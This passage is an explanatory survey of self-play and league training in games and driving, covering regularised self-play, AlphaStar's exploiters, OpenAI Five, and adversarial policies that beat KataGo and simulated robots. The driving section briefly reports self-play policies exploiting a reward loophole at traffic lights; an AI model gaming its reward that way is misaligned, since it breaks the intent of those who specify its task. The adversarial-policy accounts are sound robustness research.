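| 0.01 | (0.500, 0.005) | 0.005 | 69 |
| 0.1 | (0.495, 0.050) | 0.050 | 6.9 |
| 1 | (0.250, 0.250) | 0.354 | 0.7 |

A stronger pull toward the reference strategy makes play settle faster but farther from the equilibrium. Designers can start with a strong pull and weaken it during training. They can also wait until play settles, make the resulting strategy the new reference, and repeat. At a pull strength of 0.1, each repetition in this example removes about 90% of the remaining error.

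A moving reference also helps when some moves are plainly bad, because a pull towards random play keeps bringing those moves back. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) compared a moving reference, EMAgnet, with a pull towards uniformly random play that weakened over time. EMAgnet was less exploitable in most of the games they tried, and consistently so in games with many bad moves.

The proofs for neural-network-style learning are weaker than the simple example suggests. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) proves that policy gradient methods can reach a regularised equilibrium through self-play in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. These methods make moves more likely if they turned out better than expected. "Best-iterate" means that some strategy during training gets close to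 the equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one. The regularised equilibrium is also shifted from the equilibrium of the original game.

### Seven thousand training runs

The learning rule called magnetic mirror descent puts the same idea into a form that works for any number of moves. At each decision it chooses the new policy *π* that maximises

E[*q*(*A*)] − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ).

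The first term is the expected value of the move *A* that the policy picks. The second penalises distance from the reference policy *ρ*, and the third penalises distance from the current policy *π*ₜ. A larger *η* allows bigger steps. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose two moves are equally good, but the current policy plays one of them nine times as often as the other. If *ρ* is uniform, *α* is 1 and *η* is 0.1, one update reduces the ratio from 9 to 7.4, and further updates bring it towards 1.

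Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, noticed that ordinary policy gradient methods have had similar ingredients for years. PPO, the best known, limits the size of each update and usually gives a bonus for randomness, which acts much like a pull towards uniform play. PPO had mostly appeared in the literature as a weak baseline, but they suspected that other researchers had tuned it badly, in particular by giving it too little randomness.

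To test this they wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five games, each with between 6 and 27 million distinct situations in which a player may have to decide. One is a version of liar's dice. The others are tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with the opponent's moves hidden, each under two sets of rules. They compared three policy gradient methods (PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent) with four game-theoretic ones:

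- neural fictitious self-play,
- PSRO,
- ESCHER, which is based on CFR,
- R-NaD, which uses a moving reference policy.

Every method got 50 random settings per game, with three runs of 10 million steps for each setting. The five best settings then got ten new runs each, so that the comparison didn't depend on lucky first results. There were 7,000 runs in total.

The three policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were about equally good. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did badly in most of the games, although it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in one version of Hex, and ESCHER was never competitive. Matches between the trained agents gave similar results.

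This is strong evidence that a population isn't necessary in games of this size, but it doesn't show that naive self-play, which cycles, would work. All three winning methods started from a randomness bonus that earlier work had tuned for such games, larger than is usual for single-agent problems. Rudolph and colleagues also caution that four of the games are alike, that they tested only the original PSRO and not its many descendants, and that all the methods seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps. The last point may matter most for PSRO, which has to divide its steps among many separate best responses. Zhang and colleagues trained their PSRO variants about 15 times as long on Goofspiel.

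Karthikeyan and Pant (2025), in *DiffFP*, reach a different conclusion for games with continuous movement, such as racing. Their version of fictitious play had a success rate up to 30 times higher, on average, than the reinforcement learning baselines. They argue that ordinary policies adapt to recent opponents and neglect earlier ones. Rudolph and colleagues' results raise the question of how well those baselines were tuned.

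### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder, Hennes and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a program that learned the game by self-play without search. DeepNash uses R-NaD, which trains with a fixed reference policy for a while, replaces the reference with the latest policy, and repeats this until the reference stops changing. According to *Stratego Master*, a summary by deeplearning.ai, DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert players on the website Gravon, where it ranked third, and 97.1% of 800 games against other programs.

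*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reported a "vastly superhuman" program that cost a few thousand dollars to train, where earlier efforts had cost millions. A blog post of the same name by chrisg777 gives the program's record against the best human player as 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), a later version of the paper, describes how the program, Ataraxos, learns. Self-play starts with strong regularisation and large updates, and both shrink later. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another to move them. A third learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, so the program can search ahead from likely positions during a match. Some of the program's strength comes from this search, so the match result doesn't show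 how good the self-play policy is alone.

Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players see only part of the map, is a closer test of plain self-play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network by policy gradient with no reward except winning or losing. An abstract with the same title by Straka and Schmid lists population-based self-play among the techniques they dropped. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. If the players were evenly matched, the agent would score 32–18 or better only about 3% of the time, and 189–67 or better almost never. The agent played best with a running average of the network's weights, although this isn't the average strategy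 that the theory describes.

These matches don't measure exploitability. DeepMind (2022) said that DeepNash is very hard to exploit because its play converges to a Nash equilibrium, but that is an inference from the method, and a neural network only approximates the equilibrium. Twenty games give a human very little time to look for a weakness. The two months on a public ladder gave people more time, but a high win rate is still an average over the strategies they happened to try. Superhuman Go programs trained by self-play have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them.

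### Driving

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, applied self-play to driving rather than a game. At Apple, they built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which a single network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 per map. They trained the network with PPO on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, without any human driving data, in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs.

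Each road user gets its own random weights, hidden from the others, for goals such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. One network supplies much of the variety that PSRO gets from a population, so agents don't train only against exact copies of themselves.

Without further training, the policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. They also report more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States. But the 3 million km figure comes from their own simulator, where there was less noise than in training and every driver was a copy of the policy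 set to put safety first.

It isn't clear how much self-play contributed to the benchmark scores. On nuPlan, another of the three benchmarks, Gigaflow scored 93.8, while *CaRL* (2025) reports 93.1 for a policy trained without self-play on a thousandth of the data, though with similar computing power. *DriveZero* (2026) compares the two approaches more directly by training one policy that controls a single car and a self-play policy that also controls up to ten of the cars around it. The self-play policy did about as well on average, with twice as many updates.

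In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects against every opponent, but in driving it doesn't. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both passing on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both passing on the right. Self-play can learn either convention perfectly, yet a driver who has learned the left will crash into one who has learned the right. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes came in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one.

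*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports problems of this kind in policies built on Gigaflow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The policies got through intersections without collisions and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they scored lower than Gigaflow, ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) likewise warns that a policy that controls all the traffic often overfits to its own behavior.

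One remedy is to pull the policy towards human behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards the policy for acting like a large model of human driving, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human data to self-play. The human reference has to stay in place because the policy learns from it which convention other drivers follow, whereas the reference policy in Stratego was meant to stop the cycling and could be replaced as the program learned.

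## How did AlphaStar use agents trained to exploit others?

Some games with hidden information, such as Stratego, don't need a population of agents. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight on a map that each can see only in part, and most types of army have a counter. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against all its past versions, didn't produce strong agents for this game. Training a league of twelve agents at the same time worked better, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Nine of the twelve were there only to find weaknesses in the others.

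### The league

A StarCraft player chooses one of three races, so the league had a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. Only the main agents were meant to play people. All twelve started from networks trained to imitate human games. During training, the system regularly froze a copy of an agent and added it to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 of these copies.

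| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Current main agents and all frozen players | Main agents, current and frozen | All frozen players |
| **When a copy joins the league** | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
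| **Return to the imitation-trained start** | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with a probability of 25% |

A step is one decision by the agent. At the reported speed of about 50,000 steps per second, a main exploiter had at most 22 hours to find a weakness before it restarted. A newly restarted exploiter was much weaker than a main agent that had trained for weeks. So while it won less than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it spent half its time playing their earlier versions.

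DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a StarCraft player practise by exposing the player's flaws, not by trying to become good against everyone. An exploiter might learn a reckless early attack that fails against anyone who expects it, but the attack is still useful if the main agent can't stop it. Exploiters never play people, so their own weaknesses do no harm. Finding one weakness in one opponent is much easier than learning to beat hundreds of players. In the spinning-top account, the exploiters supply the variety that a learner needs to get past the wide middle.

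Restarting an exploiter gives it a chance to find a new strategy instead of refining its old one. The main agents still need to be able to beat the old strategy, because a frozen copy of the exploiter that uses it stays in the league.

### Choosing harder opponents more often

Fictitious self-play picks past opponents with equal probability, so it wastes many games on players that the learner nearly always beats. Vinyals and colleagues replaced it with prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). If *x*ᵢ is the learner's win rate against frozen player *i*, PFSP picks that player with probability

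*f*(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ).

The usual weighting *f* is (1 − *x*)ᵖ, which favours the opponents that the learner finds hardest, and more strongly so when *p* is large. An alternative, *x*(1 − *x*), favours opponents close to the learner's own level. With three opponents and *p* = 2, the shares of games are:

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Equal probability | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
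|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Main exploiters use *x*(1 − *x*) when they practise against earlier main agents, and struggling main agents use it too, because an agent learns little from an opponent that always beats it.

The usual weighting deals with the main flaw of the hall of fame, which is that a single champion with a decisive skill hardly affects a newcomer's score. Suppose a newcomer wins 95% of its matches against each of 999 champions but only 5% against one other champion. With *p* = 2, PFSP gives that champion about 27% of the newcomer's matches.

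PFSP can also counteract cycling. Suppose the league contains rock, paper and scissors, and the learner plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each. Against a copy of itself, paper scores highest and scissors lowest, so self-play moves the learner from scissors towards paper and it starts to cycle. PFSP with *p* = 2, counting a draw as half a win, picks rock 32% of the time, paper 50% and scissors 18%. Against this mix, rock scores an average of −0.32 per game, paper 0.14 and scissors 0.18. The learner therefore plays less rock and more of the other two, which moves it back towards the equal mixture, much as regularisation does. This works only if the league already contains all three moves, and AlphaStar uses exploiters to find any that are missing.

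AlphaStar's main agents played 50% of their games against the whole league, with opponents chosen by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), and 35% in self-play against the current main agents. The other 15% were PFSP games against past main exploiters and against old main agents they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, the main agents played those games in self-play instead.

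### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of this system in smaller runs, with one race, one map and about a twentieth of the full training. They began without exploiters and varied how the main agent chose its opponents. The last column gives its win rate against whichever of its past versions it did worst against, averaged over the run:

| Opponents | Elo | Worst win rate against its own past |
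|---|---|---|
| Latest version only (plain self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | about 70% |
| Past versions by PFSP | 1273 | about 70% |
| Half plain self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | about 70% |

Plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best method, but it was much more prone to forgetting. Its agent usually lost more often than it won against at least one of its earlier versions. Training only against past versions prevented this but lowered Elo by roughly 250 to 400 points, while mixing the two methods avoided both problems.

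They then added exploiters to the mixture. Relative population performance is a win probability here, so 50% is an even match:

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance of the league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both columns probably overstate the benefit of exploiters. The test opponents for the Elo ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, so agents that had practised against league exploiters had an advantage. The population score counts the exploiters as members of the league, which can only raise it. Still, the main agents gained 284 Elo points, more than the 185 points between the game's "Very Easy" and "Elite" built-in bots.

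In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million rock-paper-scissors loops that included at least one exploiter and in which each agent beat the next with a probability of at least 70%. They found only about 200 such loops among main agents alone. Trios that include an exploiter are perhaps 30 times as common as trios of main agents, which explains only a small part of the difference. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, but they had trained against those older agents, so this is only what Miconi calls historical progress.

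A better test used 17 strategies that Vinyals and colleagues chose by hand, such as early flying units and the cannon rush, in which a player builds cannons next to the opponent's base at the start of the game. They trained separate agents to follow these strategies and kept them out of the league. The main agents did better and better against them as training went on. (A caption in the paper has the validation agents winning more and more, apparently by mistake.)

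### Results against people

AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the official matchmaking service, with limits on how fast it could act. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server.

The final version of AlphaStar played only 30 games per race, against opponents who didn't know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. They had stopped an earlier round of games after AlphaStar's anonymity was compromised.

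Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version of AlphaStar, told DeepMind that he could still spot some weaknesses. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues noted in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar in the published Battle.net games with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. That strategy was one of the 17 in the earlier test, so AlphaStar's better results there evidently didn't mean that it could stop a human player's cannon rush.

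### How much came from human players?

AlphaStar learned from 971,000 human games, and it used them in three ways. Its networks started by imitating human play. During reinforcement learning, a penalty discouraged them from moving away from the imitation-trained network. The main agents also often received a build order (the sequence in which a player produces buildings and units) from a human game, and a reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues tested these uses in leagues without exploiters:

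| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1400 |
| The same, with the penalty and human build orders | 1540 |

Human data added almost 1,400 points, compared with 284 for the exploiters. Without human data, the agent was weaker than the Very Easy bot. Even after imitation, reinforcement learning added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play. Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries flying units, it handles them badly and loses, so ordinary trial and error teaches it to stop using them.

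The contributions of the league and the human data are hard to separate completely. The tests added exploiters only to agents that already had all the human data, so they don't show what a league could do without it. AlphaStar's exploiters also started from human-like play, and the weaknesses they found were probably ones that a player starting there could learn to exploit. But imitation alone put AlphaStar above only 84% of players, so it needed reinforcement learning in the league to reach Grandmaster level.

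### OpenAI Five's simpler mixture

OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 at about the same time, trained without exploiters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) reports that the system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none.

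OpenAI then let the public try to exploit OpenAI Five for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game. Only 29 teams beat it, some more than once, for a total of 42 losses.

This tested repeated play more directly than AlphaStar's anonymous matches did, and the simpler method did well. But OpenAI Five played a restricted version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and used hand-written rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. So the result doesn't show that the same mixture would have been enough for StarCraft II.

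OpenAI Five's exploitability was close to the maximum, even though the public had beaten it in only 0.6% of games. Berner and colleagues later trained a new agent from scratch with the final version of their system. This agent took about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI Five had and won over 98% of their games. A best response to OpenAI Five would win at least as often.

### When exploiters stop winning

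AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse over time. Vinyals and colleagues took this as evidence that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters may also have become too weak, compared with the main agents, to find the weaknesses that remained. Two later teams at Tencent rebuilt the league and concluded that the exploiters' weakness was a real problem.

In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained agents for one race, Zerg, and processed training data at about one-thirtieth of AlphaStar's rate. When they copied AlphaStar's league at this scale, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few types of units. A restarted exploiter would have needed more than ten days to train for as many steps as in AlphaStar. With fewer steps, it could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted. This problem resembles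 the disengagement between learners and testers.

Han and colleagues therefore changed where exploiters start. Some began from networks given extra training on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic. Others could continue from an earlier exploiter that won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent. This kept them competitive without always building on the strongest exploiter. In earlier trials, always building on the strongest had filled the league with strong players that used similar strategies.

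In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters used more varied units and the main agents became stronger, but the league scored only slightly higher than the copy of AlphaStar's league. After 57 days, the final agent won 35 of 36 games against players ranked Master or Grandmaster. However, Han and colleagues had also added hand-written rules to its training, such as how to respond to flying units. In addition, 24 of the wins came against two Masters who normally played other races.

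### Exploiters with goals

Huang and colleagues also found that exploiters in their own copy of AlphaStar's league gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. They suspected that searching freely through all possible strategies becomes too difficult once the main agent is strong. They therefore gave most exploiters a goal, which was to follow one of 193 strategies from human games until the next restart:

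- Exploitative exploiters started as copies of the current main agent and followed a strategy with which it often won. They looked for mistakes in how the main agent carried out its plans, such as how it controlled its units.
- Explorative exploiters started from the imitation-trained network and followed a strategy that the main agent had trouble carrying out. They looked for gaps in the main agent's knowledge of strategy.

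The main agent also got help with hidden information, from a network that predicted what the opponent was building and a reward for scouting. Huang and colleagues trained each version for five days with the same computing power, and then recorded each main agent's worst win rate against the main agents from the other versions:

| Version | Worst win rate |
|---|---|
| Copy of AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen goals for exploiters | 12% |
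| With prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With exploitative and explorative exploiters | 21% |
| With those exploiters, prediction and scouting | 50% |

Carefully chosen goals worked better than random ones, but much of the final result depended on combining the exploiters with scouting, because an agent able to stop a cannon rush can still lose to one if it doesn't scout it in time.

After ten days of training, the main agents from the complete method, ROA-Star, and from the AlphaStar copy played against all players from both leagues. The copy's agent won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's agent won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. The copy was weaker than the original AlphaStar, which trained for longer and with far more computation.

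Huang and colleagues then tested ROA-Star against players who could study it and prepare, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches had not allowed. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays and plan during the breaks, and two of them chose to be paid by results. ROA-Star won 12–8 against one and drew 10–10 with the other two.

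The score of 32–28 is too close to show that ROA-Star was better than the professionals. Its win rate also fell as they learned more about it. It won at least three of its first five games against each player, so the two who tied 10–10 with it must have won at least eight of their last 15. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could keep beating it. That is fair for 20 games per player, but the falling win rate suggests that longer practice might have changed the result.

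### Leagues since then

Later work has tried to train exploiters more efficiently and to use leagues outside StarCraft. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2023) uses knowledge of the main agent to train exploiters on less data, and reports better results than strong baselines in several games, including the commercial fighting game For Honor. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studies agents that must keep a free-rider from taking more than its share. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had an exploitability between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 for agents trained against one fixed adversary and 6 for an unprotected policy.

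Other projects use only parts of AlphaStar's method. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends PFSP because, as Vinyals and colleagues also argued, choosing past opponents at random wastes games on ones that are too weak or too strong. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner races its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise races one of 20 fixed policies, four of which learned only to drive fast laps and ignore other racers. These 20 policies add variety, but they don't adapt to the learner, so they can't find new weaknesses in it as an exploiter would.

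In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried league training without human demonstrations. They built a platform for fighting games such as Street Fighter, in which agents see only the screen, and implemented AlphaStar's league and PSRO for it. In a test described in *Reinforcement Learning*, researchers froze the trained policies and used PPO to train an exploiter against each. Policies from the league and most other two-player methods were harder to exploit than one trained only against the game's built-in opponent. But the exploiters still learned to win most of their games against every policy, including about 94% against the league-trained ones.

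## Can trained exploiters beat superhuman agents?

AlphaStar's exploiters had to keep up with main agents that were learning to resist them. An exploiter's task is easier if its target has stopped learning, as most agents do once their developers release them. Researchers who study this case call the exploiter the adversary and its target the victim.

### Robots that win lying down

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play. The robots had practised for at least 680 million time steps against random old versions of their opponents, a common protection against forgetting. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against the frozen runner for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. This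 took about eight hours on four processor cores.

The original blocker stopped the runner in 47% of games, and the adversary stopped it in 86%. The adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues masked the runner's view of the blocker by replacing its real position with a fixed one typical of the start of a game.

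| Runner | Games won by the original blocker | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Normal view | 47% | 86% |
| Masked view | 78% | 1% |

Masking the runner's view of its opponent made it play worse against the original blocker, but the adversary then almost never beat it. The adversary must therefore win through what the runner observes, not by getting in its way. Unusual behavior alone isn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of their games.

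Neither runner does better against both blockers, so no single ranking fits the results in the table. Choosing between the views at random would help, since a runner that used the masked view in a third of its games would limit each blocker to a win rate of about 57%. But self-play had never produced an opponent that made using the masked view worthwhile.

The attack didn't always work so well. In a sumo game, where falling over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots were much harder to exploit than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues think this is because four-legged victims observe fewer joint positions that an adversary can manipulate, though the two kinds of body also differ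 in other ways. None of these robots was superhuman, so stronger agents might still have resisted the attack.

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is a Go program trained by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search looks ahead from the promising moves. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked the strongest version available to them. They estimate that this version is superhuman above 128 visits.

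Their adversary also combines a network with search. AlphaZero's search uses its own network to predict the opponent's moves, while the adversary's search uses the victim's network. The adversary can query this network without limit but has no access to its weights.

The adversary started from random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the full KataGo, so it trained first against early, weak versions and moved on to a stronger one each time it won more than half its games. Later, KataGo also used increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits.

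A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary exploited this by tricking KataGo into passing while behind on points. KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. Training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo searched with 32 visits. Under human rules, the players would have agreed on which stones were dead, and KataGo might well have won. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules they used, and that its options for more human-like play were switched off.

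They then stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary. This one took 14.0% of KataGo's training computation. It used 600 visits per move, and also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo searches nearly 17,000 times as much as the adversary and needs over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. More search clearly helps, but it isn't a practical solution, and 50 games leave the last figure uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way. In five positions from games KataGo had lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

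Timbers and colleagues had already won 65% of games against an AlphaZero-style Go program with 800 visits. But Wang and colleagues estimate that this program's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman, so KataGo was the harder test.

### The ring of stones

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. Stones of one colour that are connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

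The second adversary begins with a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside, fills its liberties and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, the encirclement took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses one move before the capture.

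The ring usually decides the game. The project's web page *Cyclic attack* shows ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them. Nine of the ten games, including the adversary's two losses, were decided by more than 100 points.

Apart from this trick, the adversary plays badly. Tony Wang, a novice, beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, also novice level, after more than 2,300 games on a public server. *Human games*, another page from the project, cautions that the adversary was predicting its human opponent's moves with KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of the human would have helped much, because the adversary also does poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

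Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, without further training and while still predicting moves as if it were playing KataGo. Those are low win rates, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

People can carry out the attack more reliably. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a professional would almost certainly beat anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several top programs.

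*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) explains that such rings are rare in human games but that an attacker can reliably create them. Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but apparently no one had exploited the flaw.

### A cycle with a novice in it

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Elo can't represent this cycle. The 97.3% win rate would place the adversary about 620 points above KataGo, yet it has the rank of a novice.

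Wang and colleagues contrast this result with the spinning-top hypothesis, which says that cycles thin out among the strongest strategies. Whether the result refutes the hypothesis depends on which strategies count as strongest. In a payoff table of the adversary, KataGo and an amateur, the adversary almost always beats KataGo, KataGo almost always beats the amateur, and the amateur almost always beats the adversary. Nash clustering would put all three in one cluster. If the table also included Pelrine, he would probably beat all three and form a higher cluster alone, leaving KataGo in a cycle with two weak players.

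The hypothesis could therefore still hold for the full game of Go, with the narrow part starting above KataGo. But it would then be less useful in practice, because an agent could beat every human professional and still be in the wide part. The board-game agents that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled were standard search programs, none trained to exploit another, so cycles like this one could easily be absent from their tables.

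A cycle without weak players is also likely. A top professional would presumably beat Pelrine in a normal game, Pelrine beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals who don't know the attack. The cycle would disappear once the professional learned the attack, which people can evidently do from a few game records.

In Scientific American, KataGo's developer David Wu calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

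### Why does KataGo misjudge the ring?

Wu's own explanation starts with KataGo's architecture, a convolutional network in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that the network counts liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone.

Suppose four stones in a row have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties of their own. The running total goes 1, 1, 3, 4, and the final 4 is correct. If the row closes into a ring, the total can continue past the first stone to 5, 5, 7, 8 and so on, so a ring that is nearly out of liberties can appear to have plenty.

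Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. His best evidence is that the error disappears when he edits a position to break the ring, even if the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues found that breaking the ring by changing a single stone strongly affected a few channels in the network's 26th layer, with no comparable effect in earlier layers. Both tests show that the ring matters, but neither shows that the network is counting liberties. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* suggests that the network may be miscounting eyes instead, since a group with many liberties can still die but one with two or more eyes is always safe. Counting the same eye twice would be enough for the network to rate the group as certain to survive.

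According to the project page *Vision transformer*, a Go program with a different type of network is vulnerable too, so convolution can't be the whole cause.

A second explanation is that self-play provides too little variety. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a network's faulty count barely affects its overall performance. Self-play may also hide the fault because both players use the same network. If the network rates a ring as safe, neither player has much reason to attack it, so rings rarely die in the training games.

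The third explanation is that KataGo never learned the concept of a liberty, only a substitute that gives the same answers in ordinary play. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* takes this as evidence against the idea that all good learners converge on the same natural concepts. Wu replies that there are two simple rules. The correct one counts the distinct empty points next to a group. The other adds up the liberties found while moving from stone to stone, and is easier to compute because it doesn't require remembering which stones it has already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when their code works on branching structures but fails on loops.

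These explanations are compatible. A network's design can make the faulty rule easier to learn, and self-play can fail to correct it, leaving the network with a concept that is nearly right. Another commenter describes how this could also produce cycling. If the network can't recognise rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in one corner of the board, then lose to rings in another corner, and forget the first lesson while learning the second.

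### Agents that are harder to exploit

Longer self-play training made KataGo less vulnerable to crude attacks. A version from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to a script that placed stones at random. Wang and colleagues found that none of their simple scripts won more than 45% of games against the later version, and none worked well once it searched with four visits per move. A trained adversary could still win every game against the later version.

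An agent that plays Liar's Poker, a poker-like game, also became harder for exploiters to beat as it trained. Players in this game hold secret digits and bid on how often a digit occurs in everyone's hands combined. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained the agent, called Solly, with R-NaD, the regularised self-play method behind DeepNash. They then froze Solly at different stages of training and trained exploiters against each version.

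In a three-player game with three digits per hand, the exploiter played against two copies of Solly. It won about 1 unit per round against a version trained for only 10,000 steps, but about 0.25 against much later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round.

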